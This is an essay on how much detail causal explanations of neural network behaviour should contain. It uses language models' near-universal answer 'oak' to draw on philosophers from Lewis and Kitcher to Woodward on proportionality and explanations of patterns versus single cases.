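# Levels of granularity in causal explanations of neural network behaviour

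## What is explained: single outputs, recurring behaviours and agreement

A causal explanation of a neural network's behaviour can cite small causes, such as one number computed partway through, or broad ones, such as the fact that a company trained the network to act as an assistant. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have developed methods for tracing a computation step by step from a prompt to an answer. Philosophers of science have long disputed how much detail a causal explanation should contain, and whether explaining each case also explains the pattern that the cases form. This dispute is relevant to interpretability because much of what people want to know about networks concerns patterns, such as why a chatbot keeps flattering its users or why rival products give the same advice.

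In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak", although hundreds of familiar trees would have been correct. One can ask why a model gave that answer on one occasion, why it gives it nearly every time, or why models from competing companies all give it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

### From prompt to answer

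A neural network consists of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and passes on a result, called its activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights are set during training and then stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe language models as networks of this kind with anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of weights. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

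Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, a feedforward part processes each token's list separately, and both add their results to the list. By the last layer, the list is the sum of everything the network's parts have contributed, and a final matrix converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, explain how a score can be broken down into these contributions. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results. Apart from a rescaling step that applies to the whole sum, the score of "oak" therefore splits into the amounts that individual heads and feedforward layers added to it directly.

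Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here z(w) is the score of token w, the sum runs over every token v, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. If "oak" scores 3 higher than "maple", it is e³, or about 20, times as probable at a temperature of 1, and e⁶, or about 400, times as probable at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. At ordinary settings, the program uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token.

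The only random step is therefore the draw. If a model answers without first writing out any reasoning, ten runs of the same prompt produce the same scores, apart from rounding differences. A run that ends in "maple" differs from one that ends in "oak" only in the random number used for the draw.

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The other three stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example instructions and responses. Preference alignment makes the model more likely to produce responses that people or another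 model chose over alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

### Reading the variables and setting them

Artificial neural networks are more open to inspection than most objects of scientific study. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying them rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and the neurons do not change between experiments. They can look up the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists still struggle to map which neurons connect at all. They can also switch any neuron off or force it to a chosen value. Researchers at different institutions can even study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all knew unit 4c:447 of the image classifier InceptionV1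 as a car detector. These advantages depend on having the network's weights. Many companies keep theirs closed, so outsiders can only send prompts and read answers, which was all that Parikh's census required.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take from the philosopher James Woodward the definition of causation that most of the field relies on. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Being able to read information from a system doesn't show that the system uses it. They suggest that if someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the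 pond makes no use of the word. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. If a researcher finds a pattern of activations that reliably shows whether the prompt asked for a tree, she can test its effect by overwriting it with the pattern that goes with flowers. If the answer changes from "oak" to "rose", the pattern was among the causes of "oak". If the answer is still "oak", either the pattern had no effect on it or the same information reached the output by a second route.

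Researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly and intervene at any point, yet they still do not know how it does most of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a paradox of the field. Millière and Buckner add that an entire language model could in principle be written out as a single mathematical function, but that this alone would be useless as an explanation of its behaviour in a specific context. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite the worm *C. elegans* as a biological parallel. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, but the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The parallel is imperfect, since a wiring map leaves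 out how strongly each connection acts. Researchers do have this information for artificial networks, so a lack of data about the parts cannot be why they do not understand them.

### Three facts about "oak"

An explanandum is the fact that someone wants explained, stated precisely enough to show what it contrasts with. The contrast determines which causes are worth citing. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis asked why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. His invitation from Monash University answers the question. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it does not answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others. Similarly, the word "tree" in the prompt explains why a model answered "oak" rather than "rose", but not why it answered "oak"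 rather than "maple".

Lewis argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example, a car crash is caused by an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each of which has causes of its own. The history includes everything the crash depended on, directly or through intermediate steps, and nobody could recite all of it. Traced backwards, the causal history of the output "oak" starts with the random draw, the scores and the activations. Before those come the prompt and the weights, and before the weights come every training step and all the text that people wrote about oaks. The part between prompt and answer is unusual among causal histories because it is finite and a researcher could store a complete record of it on a disk.

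An explanation can address a single output, such as a model's answer of "oak" on one run. The question is then most naturally why it answered "oak" rather than naming some other tree on that run. The recorded computation is directly relevant to this question, and interpretability researchers have built tools for analysing it. One such tool is the attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on one another and on the output.

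The question of why this model nearly always answers "oak" concerns a pattern over many cases, and the contrast is with a model that names many different trees. If the cases are repeats of one prompt, a single computation explains much of the pattern, because it gives the probability of "oak", and a probability of 0.97 makes near-constant repetition unsurprising. The pattern is harder to explain when it holds across different prompts, such as when the request is reworded or comes in the middle of a long conversation about furniture. Each of these prompts produces different activations and has its own trace.

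To explain why different models answer "oak" is to explain why a population of networks, each with its own weights, agrees on one tree instead of each model favouring a different one. A model can be consistent without agreeing with other models. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, while models in general favoured cheddar. A correct explanation of one model's consistency might therefore not explain the agreement between models. The agreement also cannot come from models influencing each other as they answer, because one model's computation does not act on another's.

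### Four things that "level" can mean

People who discuss these questions often speak of "levels of explanation", a phrase with several meanings. In *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) distinguish their own notion of an explanatory level from levels of descriptive detail, physical scale, composition, organisation and mechanism. In work on neural networks, four meanings cause most of the confusion.

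**Scope** is the range of cases that an explanation covers: one output, one task, one model or many models. In *Advanced Large Language Models*, Chakraborty divides explanations into local ones, which explain a specific prediction, and global ones, which explain what a model has learned overall. Explaining agreement between models requires a wider scope than either.

**Grain** is how finely an explanation describes the causes. The finest descriptions use single activations. Coarser ones use features, which are directions or learned components in the activations that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as trees. Circuits are coarser still, and are sets of connected components that together carry out a computation. The coarsest descriptions use dispositions of the whole model, such as a tendency to give stock answers. Making a description coarser is not valuable in itself.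 Robertson and Wilson remark that dropping decimal places gives a new level of detail without teaching anyone anything. Philosophers who favour coarser causes usually appeal to proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause include the differences that matter to the effect and no others.

**Marr's levels** come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical form that carries out the algorithm. He et al. illustrate the levels with a cash register, which computes addition. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, though binary or Roman numerals would require other steps. Its physical form might be gears or silicon. The levels are less clear-cut in neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications and the chips at the physical level and look for explanations above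 it, while He et al. also count "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject" as a physical-level claim. Marr's levels are also a poor measure of how detailed an explanation is, because one can describe the same algorithm in three steps or three hundred.

Causes can differ in their **distance in time** from the behaviour they explain. A network's computation on the present input is a recent cause, and its training is an earlier one. In Lewis's example of a car crash, the causes include both the skid in the last second and the upbringing, decades earlier, that made the driver reckless.

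These vary independently, as four possible explanations of "oak" show. They are illustrations, and nobody has established any of them.

| Explanation | Scope | Grain | Distance in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oak" had a probability of 0.97, and the random draw fell within it | One output | Coarse | This computation |
| One attention head raises the score of the most typical member whenever a prompt asks for a member of a category | Many outputs of one model | Fine | This computation |
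| Fine-tuning on short, conventional answers makes assistants conventional | Many models | Coarse | Training |
| Certain passages about oaks shifted certain weights, which raised the score of "oak" on this prompt | One output | Fine | Training |

Marr's levels are also independent of the distinctions in the table. One could describe the attention head in the second row by the rule it follows or by the matrix multiplications that carry out the rule, and either description would cover the same range of prompts.

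An explanation can be both fine-grained and wide in scope. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and passing on what came after it. This explanation concerns particular small components but applies to repeated sequences of all kinds. In practice, though, more detailed explanations often have narrower scope. An explanation that names one neuron by its position, as with Olah's car detector, holds for only one network, because a separately trained network has different weights and may not have anything similar in the same place.

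### Whether the traces are enough

Explanations at different levels need not compete. Robertson and Wilson point out that a lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, but a lightning strike and the effect of climate change on extreme weather are not. Similarly, one can accept both a trace of how the network produced "oak" and an explanation that appeals to its training. The remaining dispute is over whether a complete causal history of each output explains the pattern that the outputs form and, if not, what does.

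Lewis held that explaining a kind of event means giving information about what the causal histories of such events have in common. For example, struck matches light because friction makes small hot spots, a compound there releases oxygen as it heats, and the oxygen helps the match head burn. On this view, a set of traces contains an explanation of a pattern if the histories resemble one another and somebody identifies the resemblance. For a single model, the weights are an obvious place to look, since all its answers pass through them. Separately trained models do not share weights, so what their histories have in common may lie in their training text and methods, which a trace from prompt to answer does not cover.

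## Why explaining every case can leave the pattern unexplained

In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published a table of London christenings covering 82 years. Boys outnumbered girls in every year. Arbuthnot reasoned that if each birth were equally likely to be a boy or a girl, boys would outnumber girls in slightly less than half of all years, so the probability of 82 such years in a row would be below (1/2)⁸², or about one in five million billion billion. He concluded that God provided extra boys because more males than females die before they can marry.

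The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2003), in *In Mendel's Mirror*, uses the table to argue that someone could explain every one of these births without explaining why boys always outnumbered girls. If he is right, a researcher could likewise trace every answer of "oak" that a language model gives without explaining why it keeps giving that answer.

### Every birth traced

Kitcher imagines a Mad Mechanist who believes that molecules explain everything about living things. The Mechanist starts with the conception of the first child in the table, describes the molecules involved and derives which sperm fertilised the egg. He follows the pregnancy to the birth, does the same for each later child, and adds up the boys and girls for each year. Once he has covered all 82 years in the table, he has derived every total, and therefore the fact that boys outnumbered girls every year.

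Kitcher denies that this explains the run. In his view the trillions of molecular details are mostly accidental, and nobody could tell from them that the run was not a fluke or that it belonged to a more general pattern. He prefers the account of a second character, the Sensible Sex-Ratio Theorist, who ignores individual births and argues from natural selection. Selection tends to equalise the numbers of males and females at sexual maturity. Since more boys than girls die before then, more boys must be born. In a city as large as London, male births should therefore outnumber female births nearly every year.

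The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli had already given a simpler reason to think that the run was no fluke, as the philosopher Elliott Sober recounts in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*. In his answer to Arbuthnot, Bernoulli pointed out that births could be random without boys and girls being equally likely, and he proposed a probability of 18/35 for a boy. With 14,000 births a year, that small difference produces a male majority in more than 999 years out of 1,000, and the probability of 82 such years in a row is about 97%. A slight bias towards boys is therefore enough to explain the long run of male years. Why human births have this bias still needs explaining, and that explanation involves selection.

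One advantage of the Mechanist's work is that following every birth would have revealed the babies missing from the christening records. The statisticians Anscombe and Hald, whom Sober cites, suspected the records because the yearly ratios vary too much to fit any fixed probability. Christenings fell from about 10,000 a year before 1642 to about 6,000 in the 1650s, and the most extreme ratios date from 1659 to 1661, around the restoration of the monarchy. Part of the pattern in the table may therefore reflect which babies people christened.

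### Fisher's argument

The selection argument is usually named after the biologist R. A. Fisher, who published it in 1930, although Carl Düsing had worked out much of it in 1884. Suppose that the second of three generations contains 60 males and 40 females, who together have 240 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average 4 children each and the females average 6. Parents in the first generation who had mostly daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than parents who had mostly sons. If children inherit the tendency to have daughters, it becomes more common and the surplus of males shrinks. A surplus of females would shrink in the same way, because sons would then bring more grandchildren.

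If m males and f females have N children between them, the males average N/m children and the females N/f, so the rarer sex always has the higher average. One tendency therefore has an advantage unless m equals f. This doesn't require monogamy, because the average for males is still N/m even if some have dozens of children and others have none.

Fisher added the cost of raising children. Suppose that parents spend c(m) on the average son and c(f) on the average daughter, counting those who die young. Each unit of resources spent on sons then brings N/(m × c(m)) grandchildren, and each unit spent on daughters brings N/(f × c(f)). Selection stops favouring either sex when the two are equal, which gives

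m/f = c(f)/c(m)

Parents as a whole then devote the same total resources to sons as to daughters. If boys die more often while their parents are still raising them, parents devote less to the average boy, so equal totals require more boys at birth. A ratio of 1.04 boys per girl, for example, would fit if parents devoted about 4% less to the average son. Kitcher's version, in which selection favours equal numbers at sexual maturity, is closer to Düsing's. In Fisher's version, deaths between independence and maturity don't affect the ratio that selection favours.

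*What Is Evolutionary Theory?* lists two of the assumptions behind Fisher's result: mating must be random, and parents must differ in their mix of sons and daughters. In 1967, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that without random mating, selection can favour a large surplus of females. In some parasitic wasps, a single female lays her eggs in a host, and her offspring mate with one another before the daughters fly off. Extra sons would only compete with their brothers, so she does best by producing just enough of them to fertilise her daughters. Unlike the Mechanist's list of births, Fisher's argument gives a reason to expect near-equality in London and identifies a condition under which it would disappear.

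Fisher's argument assumes that parents have differed genetically in the sex ratio of their offspring, but he had no evidence of genes that affect it. If parents had never differed in this way, selection could not have changed the ratio, and the surplus of boys in London would need another explanation.

### Many routes to the same end

Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) used cases of this kind to argue against the view that explaining an event means describing what caused it. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* reconstructs Sober's main example. A population contains two types, A and B, and each type has more offspring than the other when it is rare. A therefore becomes more common if it starts at 10% of the population and less common if it starts at 90%. Either way, the population ends up at the same intermediate mix and returns there after any small disturbance.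 The only exceptions are populations that start with no A or no B, since selection cannot bring back a missing type.

An equilibrium explanation cites this structure to explain why the population now has that mix. It leaves out the starting point and the route because almost every starting point leads to the same mix. Sober called such an equilibrium global. A local equilibrium attracts only some starting points, so the explanation has to include roughly where the population began. The explanation needs more of the actual history when more starting points lead elsewhere.

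Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, describes a party trick in which someone loops a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that it seems knotted, and the victim tries to remove the scissors. Unless he begins with one particular twist, he can struggle for hours. One could describe every tug that led to the final tangle, but any other sequence without that twist would also have failed, and the topology of the cord explains why.

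Sober considered equilibrium explanations non-causal because a list of possible routes doesn't specify which one the system took. Pendergraft replies that such a list is still causal information because it restricts how the system could have reached its present state. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, also accounts for equilibrium explanations within a broadly causal approach. She adds that settling all the causal facts about a phenomenon does not determine what a good explanation should include. One can accept Kitcher's complaint about the Mechanist whether or not equilibrium explanations are causal, since it concerns which causal facts the Mechanist reports and how he organises them, not whether explanation involves causes.

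### A peg, a rabbit and a bank robber

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) discusses an example that the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1975. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The dimensions explain why, since the peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. In principle, one could also derive the result from the positions and forces of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this derivation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. Almost any other arrangement of particles that kept the peg and board rigid and the same size would have given the same result.

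Putnam quoted the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who held that "a good explanation is invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". Garfinkel's best-known example, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), concerns a fox that eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit came within reach of that fox at a certain moment. Another is that there were many foxes about. The details of the encounter explain why this fox ate the rabbit at that time and place. They are much less helpful in explaining why the rabbit died rather than surviving, because with so many foxes about, another would probably have caught it. The number of foxes also helps explain the rate at which rabbits die. If doubling the foxes would raise each rabbit's monthly risk of capture from 10% to about 20%, a description of a single chase would not show this.

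Garfinkel's two answers fit different contrasts, as in Lewis's example of why he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave such questions a general form, which Kitcher adopts with reservations. A why-question has a topic (the fact in question), a contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic) and a relevance relation (which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer). A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, for example, grocery stores. Kitcher's reservation is that the contrast alone cannot determine what counts as an explanation, because any truth can explain any other unless a theory restricts the relevance relation.

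The Mechanist's histories explain how London came to have one exact record of births out of all the records it could have had. But Arbuthnot's question is why the record was one in which boys lead every year rather than one in which they don't, and an enormous number of possible records fit each description. Knowing how the actual record came about does not tell us why boys led every year unless we also know what it would have taken for them not to.

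### The argument and its critics

Combining these cases gives an argument with four premises:

1. The causal history of each case entails its outcome.
2. The outcomes together entail the pattern.
3. The conjunction of the histories does not show whether the pattern is a coincidence or would have survived other histories.
4. An explanation of a pattern must show this.

It follows that one can derive a pattern from the histories of its cases without explaining the pattern. The first two premises are concessions to the Mechanist. Under them, his derivation is perfect, so the argument does not depend on any gap in his knowledge.

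If births involved real chance, a history would determine only the probability of an outcome, and the claim that histories entail outcomes would be false. For a language model, the claim holds if the history includes the random number that selected the token. Its being false would not help the Mechanist, because he could not then derive the outcomes from their histories.

The outcomes in Arbuthnot's 82 years entail the pattern only if the list is complete and the pattern does not extend beyond it. But Arbuthnot expected to find more boys than girls in other years and other cities too, and no record of past births in London entails that. Deriving a regularity with no fixed end requires general premises. Sober considers such a derivation in his 1999 paper. Suppose that a system can have the broad property P only by having one of the detailed properties A1, A2 and so on, and that a separate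 law connects each of these with some form of the broad outcome Q. It follows that whatever has P has Q. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that this would explain the general law, because he thought that a genuine law could not consist of a list of alternatives. Sober says that the law seems less mysterious to him when he looks at the derivation. He has a good case, but unlike the Mechanist's derivation, this one covers every possible way of having P, including those that never occurred, and so it already shows that the pattern would have survived a change from one to another.

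The premise about coincidence is the most disputed, and Lewis's account challenges it most directly. He allowed information about an event's causal history to take many forms. When a star stops collapsing because no denser state is available to it, nothing in particular stopped it, and Lewis counted even this as negative information about the causal history. By that standard, the fact that almost any route would have led to the same outcome might also count. And since Lewis explained kinds of events by what their histories share, the explanation of all 82 male years could already be in the histories of the births.

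Lewis's defenders can add that the Mechanist starts too late. He begins at conception, but selection acted on earlier generations, so Fisher's account may seem better only because it includes causes that the Mechanist left out. A fair test would let him trace who had children and who did not back through thousands of generations. His record would then contain every event in the selection process. But because it would cover only one course of events, it would not show that populations starting from other sex ratios would have ended up at nearly the same ratio. To show that, he would have to calculate what would have happened under other conditions.

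Kitcher also replies that we can identify which shared feature explains a pattern only by comparison with cases outside it. Noble gases such as helium and neon hardly ever react with other substances, and chemists explain this by the gases' full outer electron shells. Every episode in which helium fails to react has a history that includes its full outer shell, as Lewis would expect. But the histories have other things in common too, including the fact that no bonds form. To pick out the electron shell as the explanation, chemists rely on a general account of what happens when other elements do react.

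The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), comes closer to connecting single cases with patterns. He starts with a full causal account of one event and removes or generalises every detail that isn't needed to derive the event, which leaves only the factors that made a difference. For one of Lewis's struck matches, he would remove the colour of the box and the exact angle of the strike but keep the friction and the chemistry. These apply equally well to other matches, so the mechanism that explains why one match lit also explains why matches light in general. If this is right, the Mechanist's mistake was that he never removed any details, and he didn't need a different kind of explanation for the pattern.

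Strevens's treatment of frequencies is especially relevant to Arbuthnot's table. Imagine a wheel with many narrow sectors of equal size, alternately red and black. People spin it thousands of times, and about half the spins end on red. The result of each spin depends on its exact speed, so a causal account of one spin must include the speed. The frequency depends instead on how the wheel responds across a range of speeds. A tiny change in speed turns red into black, so about half the speeds in any small range lead to red. As long as people's speeds vary fairly smoothly, nearly any distribution of speeds gives the same frequency. This is a fact about the wheel's mechanism, but it involves many speeds, and each spin has only one. Strevens thus explains the pattern causally without simply collecting explanations of the spins. His account seems to me compatible with the premise, because he gets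 the missing information by studying the mechanism under conditions other than the actual ones.

On Kitcher's view, too, a less extreme Mechanist would have something to investigate. Selection may explain why the human sex ratio is near its equilibrium, but not how bodies produce slightly more boys. Sperm carrying a Y chromosome may swim faster, for example, or conditions in the womb may favour male embryos.

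### Is the demand only a matter of taste?

The last premise states what an explanation of a pattern must do, and Sober (1999) questions demands of this sort. He accepts that the peg's dimensions provide a more general explanation than its particles. But he considers generality and depth to be separate virtues of explanations, and he thinks that no objective rule ranks them. The particles may not interest Putnam, but they are causally relevant in a way that the peg's colour is not, and an explanation that gives more detail than people wanted is still an explanation. If two boards are made of different materials, some scientists will want to know what the boards have in common, and others will want to know how each one produces the same effect.

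Sober supports this with an example about smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, A1 or A2, and that smokers who inhale A1 have a 20% risk of lung cancer while those who inhale A2 have a 10% risk. If half of smokers inhale each, the risk for smokers in general is the weighted average:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

No smoker in this example has a risk of 15%. "He smoked" is the more general explanation of a man's cancer, but it leaves out a difference that a doctor would want to know about. More detail can therefore improve an explanation even when the coarse description is true. Which details to keep is a separate dispute, and proportionality is the main proposal for settling it.

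This is a good reason to reject Putnam's claim that the detailed account fails to explain the peg at all. Kitcher was more cautious and left open whether a theory of explanation should rule out recitals of causal detail. The objection is less effective against the argument about patterns. Whether anyone asks if Arbuthnot's run was a coincidence may depend on their interests, but the answer depends on whether the run would have continued under somewhat different conceptions. The histories leave that question open, however interesting they are for other purposes.

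Sober also warns against confusing the description of a pattern with its explanation. Broad concepts may, as some philosophers say, "capture" patterns that a list of physical details would miss, but capturing a pattern does not explain it. The warning applies to careless versions of Kitcher's argument. If the Sex-Ratio Theorist said only that large human populations tend to have more boys, she would put London in a larger class without explaining anything. Kitcher himself similarly says that we learn very little about why a piece of copper expanded by hearing that all copper expands when heated.

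The premise also does not imply that every pattern has a deeper explanation. A fair coin could land heads 82 times in a row. The separate histories of the tosses would then be the whole explanation, apart from the fact that slightly different tosses would probably have broken the run. That fact is needed because it distinguishes the fair coin from one with heads on both sides.

### Program explanation

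The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a position between Lewis's and Putnam's. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks because a molecule hits it with enough momentum to break a bond in the glass. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have done the same. Jackson and Pettit argued that the water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will break a bond, but doesn't push on the glass in addition to the molecules. They compared the temperature's role to that of a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in a machine although the electronics do all the physical work.

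They called an account of the molecule's impact a process explanation and an account in terms of temperature a program explanation. In "In Defence of Explanatory Ecumenism" (1992), they argued that each provides information the other lacks. The process explanation describes how the crack actually came about, while the program explanation identifies what that case shares with other possible cases in which the flask would have cracked. One can therefore agree with Lewis's side that the molecules' impacts include everything that acted on the glass, and with Putnam's side that a list of those impacts omits something worth knowing.

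Their claim that temperature is not a cause is questionable. On the interventionist definition of causation that most interpretability researchers use, it arguably is one, since cooling the water would have saved the flask. But a program explanation does not depend on whether temperature is a cause. It requires a broad property that makes the outcome likely through any of many different detailed processes. Suppose we say that a language model answers "oak" because of its tendency to give stock answers. This meets the requirement only if the tendency is a real state of the network that would produce such answers through different activations on different prompts, and not just a name for the answers themselves.

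Even if all four premises hold, the Mechanist may have included every cause of every birth. The argument gives no reason to think that some further force, acting on whole populations, pushed the totals towards boys. Selection consists of individual births, matings and deaths. But he lacks a comparison between the cases he traced and others, such as births from different conceptions, populations that started with too many girls, or wasps whose offspring mate with one another. For a language model, the corresponding comparison would be between the prompts that led to "oak" and other prompts, or between the actual network and one with different weights, and even complete traces of the original answers do not include those other runs.

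## How much detail a causal explanation should contain

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. When shown a scarlet chip, it pecks. Yablo preferred to say that it pecks because the chip is red, rather than because it is scarlet, since a chip of any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Kitcher's complaint about the London births was similar, but his two explanations involved different causes, molecules and natural selection. Yablo's explanations differ only in grain, since both are about the colour of the same chip at the same moment.

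Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory autonomy* that the scarlet colour did cause the peck, although some philosophers conclude that it did not. Replacing the scarlet chip with a blue one would have prevented the peck, so the scarlet colour meets the interventionist definition of a cause. He considers "the chip was scarlet" true but a poorer explanation than "the chip was red", because it leaves out the fact that a crimson chip would also have been pecked. If both explanations are true, ranking them requires some criterion other than truth.

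### Proportionality and stability

Woodward judges explanations by how well they answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Proportionality applies this idea to the choice of variables. His 2010 definition of proportionality required a description of the cause to convey accurately when each possible effect would occur, and not to distinguish between states of the cause that have the same effect.

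Dividing chips into scarlet and non-scarlet is inaccurate, because a crimson chip counts as non-scarlet but still makes the pigeon peck. A list of every shade with the pigeon's response to each is accurate, but it separates scarlet from crimson even though the pigeon pecks at both. Dividing chips into red and non-red is accurate and avoids unnecessary distinctions.

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it would still hold if the background conditions changed. The pigeon responds to red only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. If it also responded only in the cage where it had learned to peck, the relation would be less stable. Proportionality, by contrast, depends on how someone describes the cause.

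### Conditional irrelevance

The exact shade of the chip matters to the pigeon, since a change from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But if the chip has to stay red, changing its shade makes no difference. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Let C be the coarse variable (red or not), F the fine variable (the exact shade) and E the effect. F is irrelevant to E, conditional on C, if

P(E | do(C = c), do(F = f)) = P(E | do(C = c)) for every f compatible with c

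Here do(...) means that an intervention sets the variable. In words, once C has been set to c, also setting F to any value compatible with c does not change the probabilities of the effect. The values must be compatible because a chip cannot be kept red while being made blue. Woodward's definition also requires that C and F each make a difference to E when nothing else is fixed, which excludes details that never mattered, such as a serial number on the back of the chip.

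An explanation in terms of a coarse variable C is autonomous, in Woodward's sense, when the finer details are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that once C is fixed, varying them does not change the effect. It is not enough that C can take many detailed forms. A red chip can be scarlet or crimson, but explaining a pigeon's response by the chip's redness is autonomous only if the pigeon responds in the same way to every shade of red.

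Whether a detail is relevant also depends on what is being explained. If the pigeon pecked harder at brighter reds, the shade would matter to how hard it pecked but not to whether it pecked. Woodward gives the example of a gas. Given its temperature and other large-scale properties, the motions of individual molecules make almost no difference to much of its behaviour, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm the gas.

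Woodward designed his criteria mainly for repeatable phenomena, and he thinks that critics who focus on single events make the problem of detail look worse than it is. The electric field around an actual wire depends on irregularities in the metal and on every charge nearby, so a full explanation might never end. Physicists usually explain only the part of the field that comes from the charge along the wire, and that part recurs from one wire to the next. Choosing to explain a regularity therefore removes many details before anyone applies a test of proportionality.

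### A unit with six values

To illustrate the tests, suppose that a hidden unit (one between a network's input and output) takes the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The network answers "oak" if the value is above 0 and "maple" otherwise. On one run the value is 2, so the answer is "oak". Changing the value to 1 or 3 would still produce "oak", while changing it to any of the negative values would produce "maple". The exact value therefore does not affect the answer once the sign is fixed.

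To test stability, suppose also that another part of the network can raise the threshold to 1.5, so that a value of 1 produces "maple". The table compares four explanations of why the network answered "oak" rather than "maple".

| Explanation | Correct for all six values | No needless distinctions | Exact value conditionally irrelevant | Still correct at a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
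| The value was 2 and not any other | No | No | No | No |
| The value was 2 and not −2 | No, covers only two | Yes | Trivially | Yes |
| The value was 2, and a list gives the answer for each of the six values | Yes | No | Trivially | No |
| The value was positive and not negative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"Trivially" means that the explanation already specifies the exact value, so no finer detail is left to change. Only the explanation that cites the sign is correct for all six values without drawing needless distinctions. It is less stable, though, because raising the threshold makes it wrong about a value of 1. The comparison between 2 and −2 stays correct after that change, but only because it doesn't cover the other four values, so a narrow claim can be more stable than one that covers every value.

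### Too much detail or too little

The comparison between 2 and −2 is adapted from an objection in Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). She considers a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value corresponds to one outcome, and the variable meets the 2010 definition just as "red or not red" does. One can construct a pair like this for any event that has a cause. Proportionality as Woodward first defined it therefore gives no reason to prefer the coarser explanation.

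Franklin-Hall argues that the obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover all the ways the effect could have come about or failed to, goes too far in the other direction. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. The most complete explanation would then be that it saw red, was offered food, was tickled or had its brain stimulated. Garfinkel's example of foxes and rabbits raises the same difficulty. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, but a complete variable would also have to include floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse burrows.

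Requiring stability as well does not solve the problem. Each route to pecking has its own background conditions, such as light for the red chip, so a claim about all the routes needs more conditions to hold than a claim about red alone. But those conditions can be written into the variable, to give "red in good light with healthy eyes, or food under whatever conditions food requires, and so on". The resulting claim covers every route and holds whatever the background, yet it gives almost no information about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further restriction on variables. They could admit only metaphysically "natural" properties or only those that people can manipulate, but she has doubts about both.

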